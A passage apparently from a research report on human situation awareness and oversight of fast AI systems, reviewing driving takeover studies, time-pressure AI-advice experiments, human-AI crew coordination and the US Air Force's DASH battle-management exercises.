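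Wickens, a co-author of the 2014 meta-analysis, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that a simpler or more elaborate version of the trade-off model would answer some of David Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

### How long drivers take to resume control

The most precise measurements of people taking back control come from driving studies. In conditionally automated cars, drivers may do something else while the car drives, but must be ready to take over when it issues a takeover request. In a simulator, researchers can give every driver the same request and time the response. They usually measure takeover time, which is the time from the request until the driver switches off the automation.

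In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured takeovers when nothing dangerous was happening. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 drove at a simulated 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest.

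Eriksson and Stanton report that drivers with a secondary task were slower on average to take back control, and that their times varied more. They want designers to allow for the whole range of times, because a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others. The same applies to a weapon system that gives its operator a fixed period to object.

These drivers had no reason to hurry, so their longest times don't show how slow people would be in an emergency. In earlier experiments with urgent requests, the median time was 2.5 seconds, though some drivers needed up to 15. Urgency makes people respond sooner, but they may not understand the situation any sooner.

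Research on partial automation, where the driver has to keep watching the road, has produced less consistent results. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

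### Taking the wheel before understanding the road

Takeover time measures how long a driver takes to regain control of the car, but the driver may not understand the traffic until well after that. Suppose a driver who has been reading takes the wheel three seconds after a request, but needs another seven to notice that a faster car is approaching in the next lane. The recorded takeover time would be three seconds. If the driver changes lanes after five seconds, before noticing the faster car, the quick takeover has made the situation more dangerous.

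Some experiments therefore also examine how well people drive after taking over, for example how sharply they brake or steer. Researchers use so many measures that their results are hard to compare, and smooth driving may only mean that the road was empty. Researchers could measure awareness more directly by freezing the simulation at different times after the takeover request and asking drivers where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and which of them is a danger. The answers would show how each level of awareness recovers.

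Most takeover experiments in driving leave out the time people need to notice that something is wrong, because the car sounds an alarm. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, argues that people who are out of the loop are slow to detect a problem and then slow to regain their understanding of it. An AI system that wrongly labels an airliner "hostile" with high confidence gives no alarm, because it has not detected its own mistake. The crew has to find the error before it can begin to recover, so takeover times from driving probably underestimate how long a correction would take.

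Laboratory participants also expect to take over. In Kaber and Endsley's game, control returned to the student three times in ten minutes. According to figures in Endsley's presentation, Google's self-driving cars averaged 5,596 miles between disengagements in 2017, when the automation stopped driving the car. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that would be one disengagement about every 187 hours. The students took over more than 3,000 times as often, so they had far more reason to stay ready. Endsley uses the term "automation conundrum" for the problem that as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know when they have to take over.

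### Separating speed from passive monitoring

These experiments mainly varied how much of the work the computer did, or what else the person was doing. They did not compare a slow computer with a fast one doing the same job. Their results therefore support only part of the theory that a faster partner leaves people with an outdated understanding of the situation. They suggest that people can lose understanding simply because they no longer make the decisions, which could happen even with a machine no faster than they are.

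The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is passive monitoring, slowing the AI down will not help much unless people use the extra time to make some decisions themselves. If the cause is speed, involving people more in the decisions may overload them, as joint planning seems to have done in the box game.

A version of that game could separate the two causes. The computer would choose and eliminate boxes at one of two speeds, say one every ten seconds or one every second. At each speed, some participants would only watch, while others would also have to state which box they would choose next. The experimenter would freeze the screen to measure awareness, then make the computer fail without warning and record how long each participant took to notice, to act and to understand the new situation.

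If passive monitoring is the main cause, people who only watch should lose understanding at both speeds, and those who make choices should keep more of it. If speed is the main cause, everyone should do reasonably well at the slow speed and badly at the fast one. Participants who make choices might even do worst at the fast speed, because each choice would take their attention away from several new events. Both causes could also contribute, in which case understanding would suffer most when people only watch a fast system.

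The experiment would have to keep the number of boxes on the screen the same at both speeds, for example by adding new ones as fast as the computer removed them. Otherwise a faster computer would leave an emptier screen, which is easier to understand, and that could hide the harm caused by its speed. It would also need trained professionals and sessions long enough for failures to be rare.

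## Laboratory studies of AI advice under time pressure and of coordination in mixed teams

Some experiments vary how much time people have, which reproduces the speed gap between people and AI more closely than varying how much of the work the computer does. In most of these experiments, an AI system immediately recommends an answer, and a person under time pressure has to decide whether to accept it.

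### Taking advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens, given the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but less suitable one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less suitable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A participant who always followed it would have scored 0.70 on average.

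In the larger of two experiments, 316 participants spent 20 minutes solving puzzles about how to treat aliens. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's recommendation and a short reason along with each puzzle, and a third had to answer first but could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Part of each group had a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero. Nothing else happened when the time ran out, so these participants felt hurried but could still answer.

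| | Score: no timer / timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer / timer | Poor advice followed: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI answers first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Person answers first | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

"Poor advice" here means any recommendation other than the best medicine. When the AI answered first, time pressure led participants to follow much more poor advice but barely lowered their scores. The AI was usually right, and some of the poor advice still earned half a point. Time pressure lowered scores far more among people without AI.

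Under the timer, participants who answered first followed less of the poor advice than those who saw the AI's answer first, but took 14 seconds longer on each puzzle. The difference in score between the two groups was not significant. At these average speeds, a person would complete about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score roughly 22 points if the AI answers first, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points if the person does. The faster method might be better in an emergency room, where patients may die waiting, but it is harder to defend when each answer may launch a missile.

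In the smaller experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. The timer did not significantly increase how often they followed poor advice, possibly because people who had worked against it kept hurrying after it disappeared. If military staff behave the same way, they may not return to careful checking in a quiet hour after a busy one. However, nobody in this experiment had military training or anything serious at stake.

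Participants also differed a good deal. Swaroop and colleagues split them into two equal groups by how often they followed poor advice. Under the timer, both groups scored higher than people without AI, but only the group that followed poor advice less often also beat the AI alone. This comparison is partly circular, since people who reject bad advice will usually score higher. But the groups differed in much the same way when the researchers sorted people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and scored them on the second ten.

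Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would follow poor advice, so an employer would have to watch people at work to identify them. In an exploratory analysis of hard, timed puzzles, participants who followed the AI heavily scored 55% when the AI answered first and 70% when they answered first. Other participants gained little from answering first.

### Whichever answer comes first

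Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had for two stages of a decision. Participants gave a first answer to a spatial-reasoning or counting task, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Less time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. When people had less time to consider the suggestion, they were less likely to follow it, which seems to contradict the alien experiment.

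The order of events may explain the difference. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people already had their own answer when the second limit began, and hurry made them keep it. When the AI answered first in the alien experiment, hurry made people keep the AI's answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first answer they meet and adjust away from it, but under time pressure they stop adjusting too soon. This explanation does not fit the alien experiment perfectly, because hurried participants who answered first also followed slightly more poor advice. But the timer in that experiment hurried both stages, so the effects of hurrying each one are hard to separate.

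If anchoring is the cause, a large speed gap makes it worse, because a fast AI will nearly always answer before the operator has formed a view. On the warship from the earlier examples, the label "hostile" appears after six seconds, and the operator interprets everything they notice afterwards with that label already in mind.

More time helps people reject bad advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) included trials in which the AI's prediction was wrong. Participants disagreed with these predictions about 15 percentage points more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. However, only 15 of the 47 participants who answered a question about their use of the time said they had frequently used all of it.

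People also relied more on AI advice under time pressure in a professional task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested 28 participants on pathology cases and measured how far their answers moved from their own estimates towards the AI's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is adopting the AI's answer. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. Participants who were more confident in their unaided decisions tended to rely on the AI a little less. The measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so the rise alone doesn't show that participants made worse decisions.

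### When following the AI is the accurate choice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. But following an AI without checking it may be the most accurate choice available. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether this should be called a bias, and notes that people working with an AI usually do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Many of them would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

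The following example shows when checking is worthwhile. It uses two figures from the alien experiment but treats every answer as either right or wrong. In 100 cases, the AI is right in 70 and a hurried person working alone is right in 51.

- If the person accepts every recommendation, the pair is right in 70 cases.
- If the person ignores the AI, the pair is right in 51.
- If the person checks, corrects 12 of the AI's 30 errors and spoils 7 of its 70 right answers, the pair is right in 75. That is close to what hurried participants achieved with AI in the alien experiment.
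- If the person has less time, corrects only 6 errors and spoils 14 right answers, the pair is right in 62, which is worse than accepting everything.

Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the chance that the person fixes a wrong recommendation, and s the chance that they spoil a right one. The pair's accuracy is then a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f, and checking improves on blind acceptance only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person must be more than 2.3 times as likely to fix a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. As AI systems become more accurate, a hurried check is more likely to reduce the pair's accuracy on average, unless the people checking improve too. This quantifies Bainbridge's worry about asking people to supervise a computer that does the job better than they do.

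Improvements in AI since the alien experiment don't by themselves make its results out of date. The researchers set the AI's accuracy themselves, so the results describe how people treat advice of a known quality. But hurried participants would gain less by checking a current system that is right far more than 70% of the time.

An AI's overall accuracy can be a bad guide to whether a particular recommendation is safe to follow. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unidentified aircraft are hostile, and the AI labels 95% of hostile aircraft and 95% of harmless ones correctly. It will label 68 aircraft "hostile", of which 19 are hostile and 49 are harmless, so only 28% of its "hostile" labels are right. An operator who accepted every label would therefore be wrong about most of the aircraft the crew then considered shooting at. The operator could sensibly accept "harmless" labels at a glance, since nearly all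 of them are right, and spend the time saved checking the 68 "hostile" ones. But the one hostile aircraft labelled "harmless" might matter more than many false alarms.

Whether a person shows automation bias depends on what they could have found out in the time they had. An operator who has ten seconds and no evidence except an AI's label for an aircraft cannot tell a wrong label from a right one, so following a wrong one is not automation bias. The same operator would show automation bias if another screen plainly showed the aircraft climbing along a civil air route, and they had time to look but didn't, or looked and discounted it. Counting how often people follow wrong advice does not separate these cases. A better experiment would also record which evidence people looked at, and test whether they follow the AI less when that evidence contradicts it.

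In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied whether greater transparency helps people managing uncrewed vehicles under time pressure use automated advice more accurately.

### A software pilot in a drone crew

In the advice experiments, one person answers one question at a time. Members of a crew also have to pass information to each other before someone needs it. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports on a project that studied what happens when software replaces one member of a three-person crew.

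The project's simulator, which *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* also describes, reproduces the work of flying a reconnaissance drone. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the aircraft and a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. The crew tries to photograph as many targets as possible in each 40-minute mission. Nobody can do this alone. For example, the pilot must know about restrictions near a target before reaching it, and fly at a height and speed that suit the camera.

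McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared thirty crews in three groups of ten. The pilot was the software agent in one group, an inexperienced person in another, and an experimenter who knew the job well in the third. People filled the other two seats in every crew. Over a whole mission, crews with the software pilot performed about as well as crews with the inexperienced human pilot, but they dealt with individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did best. A pilot who coordinates well can apparently improve the performance of a crew whose other members are new to the task.

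The crews' messages help to explain the differences. Cooke's group distinguishes between pushing information (volunteering it) and pulling it (asking for it). A navigator pushes information by sending the next target's height limit before the pilot asks. Crews with the software pilot pushed and pulled less than all-human crews. Across the crews, those that pushed more tended to have better team awareness and performance. This correlation doesn't establish that pushing helped, because a crew that already understands its task well may find it easier to see what a colleague will need. But it is consistent with the efficiency results, since a crew that has to ask for each fact will usually spend longer on each target.

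*Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) defines team situation awareness as getting the right information from the right person within the right amount of time to overcome an unexpected event. The researchers therefore measured it by putting a "roadblock" in the crew's way and observing how its members coordinated a response. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on this research, reports that mixed crews scored significantly lower than all-human crews. The review attributes the difference to software that did not anticipate or coordinate well, especially when something unexpected happened.

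This measure includes time, which SAGAT leaves out. It also depends on communication, so it may underrate a crew whose members each understood the problem without talking about it. Asking the navigator and the photographer SAGAT questions during the same roadblock would show whether they had failed to understand the event or had understood it but failed to coordinate their response.

Mixed crews also adapted less when they faced something new. Grimm, Demit and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, studied this flexibility using entropy, which rises when a crew reorganises itself and falls when it keeps to a stable pattern. The maritime review describes mixed crews as structurally rigid. In a later experiment, analysed by Lematta (2019), the crews flew ten missions in which the researchers made the automation or the software pilot fail. A stable routine may work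 well until one crew member fails and the others have to find a new way to get the same information.

The drone crews show that teams can coordinate poorly even without a large speed gap. The researchers varied who the pilot was but not how quickly the pilot worked, so the results don't show how a faster teammate would affect a crew. A faster pilot that didn't volunteer information would probably cause more trouble, because the others would have less time to notice what was missing and ask for it.

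McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, got a different result in a simulation of emergency response. They compared all-human teams, teams of two people and one AI agent, teams of one person and two AI agents, and all-AI teams. Mixed teams did better than all-human teams on team awareness and score, and all-AI teams did best. Yet people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did.

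Together with the drone results, this suggests that the task and the skill of the software matter more than whether a team is mixed. In the emergency simulation, highly skilled AI agents could improve a team's results even if the people on it understood less of what the team was doing.

The software pilot also predates current language models. A present-day model could easily write a message such as "height limit 3,000 feet at the next target", but it would still have to judge when a busy colleague needed the message, and its colleagues would have to interpret its silence.

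### Waiting as a signal

People get some idea of how clear a case is from how quickly an experienced colleague answers. A warship commander, for example, might hear doubt when an operator pauses before saying "hostile". Software that displays every label after six seconds, however hard the case, gives no such hint.

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, tested how people and AI models use such cues with a simplified version of the card game *The Mind*. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play all of them in ascending order, but they cannot communicate or see each other's cards. There are no turns, so each player waits until they think they hold the lowest card left, then plays it. The game has ten levels, and each player starts with one card on the first level and ten on the last.

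A simple strategy is for players to wait in proportion to the gap between their own card and the last card played. At half a second per number, a player holding 50 after somebody has played 20 would wait 15 seconds. If both players keep exactly the same tempo, they never make a mistake, but they waste time because neither learns anything from the other's silence.

A player can do better by treating silence as evidence. Suppose the player with the 50 knows that the partner's lowest card is either 30 or 70, and at first thinks they are equally likely. A partner with the 30 would probably have played it early, so each second of silence makes the 70 more likely. In the model that Yang and colleagues used, the chance that a partner holding card k is still waiting after t seconds is exp(−(t/w)²), where w is half a second for each number between k and the last card played. In this example, w is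 5 seconds for the 30 and 25 seconds for the 70. After 5 seconds of silence, Bayes' rule gives a 72% chance that the partner holds the 70. After about 7 seconds, the chance passes 85%, the model's threshold for playing, so the player can play the 50 in less than half the time the simple strategy requires.

The experiment paired 150 people with software partners that used one of these strategies or played at random. Some partners also adjusted their tempo after each card, giving 30% weight to the latest observation. For example, a partner with an estimate of half a second per number would revise it to 0.65 seconds after a card was played at one second per number. Yang and colleagues found that the strategy of treating silence as evidence best described people's behaviour.

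The researchers then gave the same task to AI models. Three, including GPT-6 Astra, played in real time on the same screen as the people, although they saw it as a series of screenshots. Ten language models played in text alone, and the researchers asked them at successive points in simulated time whether to wait or play a card. The evidence-based strategy also best described how the most capable language models played, and these models could match or beat people at getting the cards in order. But unlike people, none of the models adapted efficiently to a partner's behaviour during a game. The language models' results also depended on how the prompt described the passing of time.

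A current AI model can therefore draw sensible conclusions from a partner's pause, but it may keep misreading someone who is slower or faster than it expects. During an hours-long watch, a person's pace changes with tiredness and workload. An AI that failed to adjust could mistake a tired operator's long pause for doubt, or a quick approval for a careful one.

People might misread a much faster partner too. If the partner in the example played ten times as fast, one second of silence would make it 98% certain that the partner held the 70. A person used to a human tempo would learn almost nothing from that second. Yang and colleagues did not test such a partner, and they chose the starting tempo of their software partners after pilot tests. People may learn an unfamiliar tempo if it is regular, but practice will not help them react to differences too short to notice.

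### Changes of pace against a rival

An auction experiment provides some evidence on whether people change their pace to match a machine's. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid in real time against another person or an AI agent. Both bidders had to pay their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Each pair played 30 rounds, and a bidder who was behind had 10 seconds to bid again before the round ended.

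The researchers trained the AI agents to reproduce human response times, but the agents were slower than people, with a median of 1.07 seconds per bid compared with 0.68. Participants responded about 21% more slowly to an agent trained to play optimally than to another person. They were about 15% slower with an agent trained to imitate people, but that difference could have been due to chance.

What the researchers told participants about their opponent affected how high they bid but had no detectable effect on how quickly they bid. The median price rose by 6.7% of the prize's value when people heard that their opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8% when they heard that it might be an optimising machine. The speed of the opponent's latest bid had no detectable effect on whether people kept bidding.

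People in this auction seem to have matched the pace they encountered rather than the pace they might have expected from a machine. If people also do this with a very fast AI, they may hurry unnecessarily, but an experiment with slow agents can't show that they would. The participants were also rivals, with no reason to slow down so that an opponent could keep up, whereas designers can build an AI teammate to wait for the people who depend on it.

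## Air Force exercises that compare AI planners with human battle managers

US Air Force air battle managers sit in a radar aircraft or a ground station, follow events over a wide area, and decide which aircraft, weapons and sensors should deal with each problem. Since April 2025, the Air Force has timed some of them against working AI software in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They do the exercises first without AI and then with it.

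The exercises take their tasks from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a description of military command that the Air Force developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model breaks command into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each of the first three DASH events covered one of the 13. In September 2024, before these events, DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that people made almost all the decisions behind a battle plan, using software that only presented information.

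A DASH event lasts two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that battle managers first run a simulated operation with their usual tools while programmers watch. The programmers then write software to help with the decision in question, test it in similar simulations and revise it in response to the battle managers' comments.

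This order favours the AI because the battle managers have had practice by the time they use the software, and the programmers have tuned it on scenarios much like the final one. A fresh crew working without AI at the end of the fortnight would show how much of the gain came from practice.

### DASH 1: which actions are possible

The first event, in April 2025, concerned what a crew can do about something it has found. The crew might attack an enemy launcher, for example, or send fuel to a friendly unit. The battle manager has to decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for American and Canadian crews.

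The Air Force's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), quotes the officer in charge as saying that people with software took one-seventh as long to make decisions, on average, as people alone. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided crews and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

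Only the seven-fold figure describes people and software working together. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems people could address, but the officer had said that the software addressed twice as many. A crew may receive twice as many answers from the software without dealing with twice as many problems.

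### DASH 2: which weapon to use

In July 2025, six companies and a military team worked on choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager, said that a single attack may need one weapon on one aircraft, another on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Another participant said the whole process took about 10 minutes without AI. With AI, a ranked list of options appeared for each new task, often with reasons.

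Maj. Gen. Robert Claude later told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. But he added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The AI probably had no weather data. The commander of the unit that hosts the exercises told DefenseScoop that some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data, which a person would have considered automatically.

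A battle manager who looks only at such a plan will see a suitable weapon matched to a suitable target. To catch the error, they must know about the cloud from another source and think of it at the right moment. Catching subtle errors therefore takes more situation awareness than catching absurd ones.

The U.S. Department of War's official account of DASH 2, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This doesn't contradict the general. People make mistakes too, but a tool that has the same error rate and produces far more plans also produces far more bad ones.

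### DASH 3: complete plans

The third event, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. Each had to include the main attack, supporting measures such as refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences, and the order in which these should happen. Seven teams wrote software, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own base was damaged. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

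*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

Col. John Ohlund, who led the experiment, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants knew air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and had them use unclassified approximations of their usual data. Under pressure, participants often forgot or misremembered their briefing, which was about 20 pages long.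 The software received the same briefing, but the company with the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the tool.

The 48% therefore measures how people performed outside their training. That is still useful to know, because a real war could present them with unfamiliar problems under stress, but it does not show how well they plan the operations they know. A fairer test would also have given them the material in a form prepared for their use.

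The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. If seven tools each had a true validity rate of 85% and submitted 30 plans, the best score would average about 93% by luck alone, and would reach 97% or more in nearly three in ten such contests. Averaging the scores of all the tools, or testing the winner again, would correct for this. Even 85% would be far above the 48% for people, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

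If the figures are roughly right, human checks could do more harm than good. By the earlier rule for AI advice, checking a tool that is right 97% of the time helps only if the checker is more than 32 times as likely to fix a bad plan as to spoil a good one. People who wrote valid plans less than half the time may not manage that under the same conditions.

On the other hand, spotting a flaw in a finished plan can be easier than writing a sound one. A valid plan may also be incomplete. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the exercise, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. People may contribute more by finishing the AI's plans than by catching its errors.

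### The 2026 events: several tools in a chain

In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three tasks in a larger event called MASH, where the M stands for "Multi". One tool proposed options for dealing with a target, the next matched weapons to each option, and the last built a plan around the match. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a different team supplied each tool in each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Space Force members joined the crews.

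Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that early trends matched those from the previous events. The most specific figure comes from Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He recalls that a single task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software they completed five or six. This is one participant's estimate, and the team had also had a week's practice.

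Errors can compound when AI tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final plan is right only 73% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a chain covering all 13 battle-management decisions at 97% each would be right 67% of the time. An early error is also harder to spot in the final plan. If the first tool wrongly identifies a vehicle as a target, the last may produce a well-constructed plan to destroy it, and a battle manager who sees only that plan has little reason to question whether the vehicle is a target.

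Another DASH followed in summer 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the operation. Ohlund said the exercises were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test human judgement better, but they make validity harder to score, because experts may disagree about which plans are good. The official account gives no figures for speed or validity.

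### What the speed claims compare

The published figures for speed range from about five-fold to 400-fold, mainly because they compare different things.

| Published figure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold, DASH 1 | Average decision time of people alone | Average decision time of people with software |
| 16-fold, DASH 2 | Time for people's recommendations | Time for the software's recommendations |
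| 400-fold, DASH 2 | 320 seconds for each human plan | 0.8 seconds for each AI plan |
| "Up to 90% faster", DASH 3 | Time with traditional methods | Time for the software's recommendations |
| Five or six tasks in place of one, MASH | 50 to 60 minutes per task for a crew | About 10 minutes per task for a crew with software |

Breaking Defense calculated the 400-fold figure from General Claude's numbers. The humans produced three plans in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds, while the AI produced ten in eight seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds. But a commander who needs a set of options waits 16 minutes for the humans' plans and eight seconds for the AI's, which is a 120-fold difference. The rest of the 400 comes from counting the AI's larger number of plans as extra speed.

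Ohlund did not give the two times behind the 16-fold figure. The official account says the software took less than ten seconds, so the humans would have taken less than 160 seconds. That is less than half the time General Claude's figures imply for each human plan, so the two officers were probably timing different steps.

"Up to 90% faster" presumably means that the software cut the time by up to 90%, making it up to ten times as fast. A literal 90% increase in speed would produce less than twice as many plans per hour. The drop from 19 minutes to under one minute is larger, at about 95%, which makes the software at least 19 times as fast. The 90% figure may include some human work or other tasks, but the Air Force has not explained it.

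The two figures for people working with software, about seven-fold and five- or six-fold, are fairly close to each other and much lower than most of those for software alone. This would be expected if human work takes up most of the remaining time. Suppose a crew receives ten plans in eight seconds and takes five minutes to choose one. The whole process takes 308 seconds instead of 960, which is about three times as fast, not 120 times. Doubling the software's speed would save only another four seconds.

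The programmers built these tools in two weeks or less, mostly in 2025, so the tools' speed and validity are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The time a crew needs to understand a plan will probably change more slowly. As the software improves, that time will make up an even larger share of the total, and commanders who want to move faster will have little else to shorten.

### Three hundred plans for each problem

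In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of one company's solutions would need 50 minutes for one problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. People took about 16 minutes to write three plans of their own. Ten seconds is probably also too short to realise that cloud would stop an infrared weapon from detecting its target.

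The software shortened the operator's work by ranking its solutions according to the evolving situation and the commander's intent (a statement of what the operation should achieve). If the operator reads only the top three solutions for a minute each, a problem takes three minutes and 20 problems fill the hour. This is just about possible, but the operator sees only 1% of the options.

An operator who sees only the software's top three plans also can't see the trade-offs among all the plans. The software might rank a quick strike that exposes a tanker aircraft above a slower one that puts nobody at risk. If the slower strike is 40th on the list, the operator won't know it exists, or how heavily the software weighed speed against risk. The top three may also be almost the same plan with different take-off times, which would leave the operator little to choose between.

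Errors that many plans share are even more dangerous. If 30% of solutions are bad and the errors are independent, the chance that the top three are all bad is less than 3%. But if a tool has no weather data, its top three plans may all use infrared weapons, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. In that case the operator would do better to check the software's inputs than its plans, because confirming once that it has the current weather would rule out this error in all 300 solutions.

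Ohlund uses "on the loop" for a similar arrangement. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the colonel describes a computer that makes, sorts and sequences all the recommendations before a person makes "some final decisions". By the more common definition, that person is still in the loop, but the software has already rejected most of the alternatives by the time they look.

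Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who managed the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested limiting AI to narrow uses at first. He thinks people can still check the AI in those uses because they have a good sense of what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

The DASH exercises, by contrast, included satellites, ships and cyber operations. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that a battle manager like him would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when something needed investigating, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. But he also admitted that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. The AI's suggestions are therefore most useful in the areas its users know least about, where they are also least able to recognise a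 bad suggestion.

### What the exercises did not measure

The published results cover speed, the number of options and their validity, but the Air Force has not published a situation awareness score from any of the events. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, also collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. In the account of the summer 2026 event, Elizabeth Frost of the Research Laboratory says the data confirm that battle managers in the air and space services face the same mental challenges, and that a well-designed team of people and machines can free some of an operator's mental resources. ExecutiveGov says the data are about workload.

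Low workload can't replace a measure of situation awareness, because an operator who approves the first plan on every list will have little to do and may know very little about the battle. All three tasks also involve choosing an action, which the pooled laboratory experiments suggest is the riskiest part of the work to automate. The exercises may still have improved awareness, since officials told DefenseScoop that the software helped operators understand the scenario, but this was an impression rather than a measurement.

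The published figures also do not show how many bad plans the battle managers caught. The 97% in DASH 3 describes the plans as the software generated them. The plans people approved might have been better, because someone corrected them, or worse, because someone in a hurry picked one of the few bad ones.

The Air Force could test crews' situation awareness without much extra work. In DASH 3, the organisers introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. They could announce a closure to the crew but not to the software, then count how often the crew approved a plan that used the airfield. A few SAGAT freezes would show whether people who approved a plan knew what it assumed and which aircraft it put at risk. In some runs, the organisers could switch the software off halfway through and see how well the crew carried on.

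### Comparable military trials

The same unit ran a comparison in June 2025, separate from the DASH series. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) describes how teams planned responses to targets that appeared during an operation, without relying on the AI. Observers then compared the teams' plans with recommendations from an application built under the Maven Smart System, which American forces also use in real operations. The organisers limited the number of problems to focus on accuracy.

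This design shows what people would have done without seeing the AI's suggestion, which avoids the anchoring seen in the laboratory. It takes at least as long as unaided planning, so it suits evaluation better than combat. The official account does not report how often people and software agreed, or which was right when they differed.

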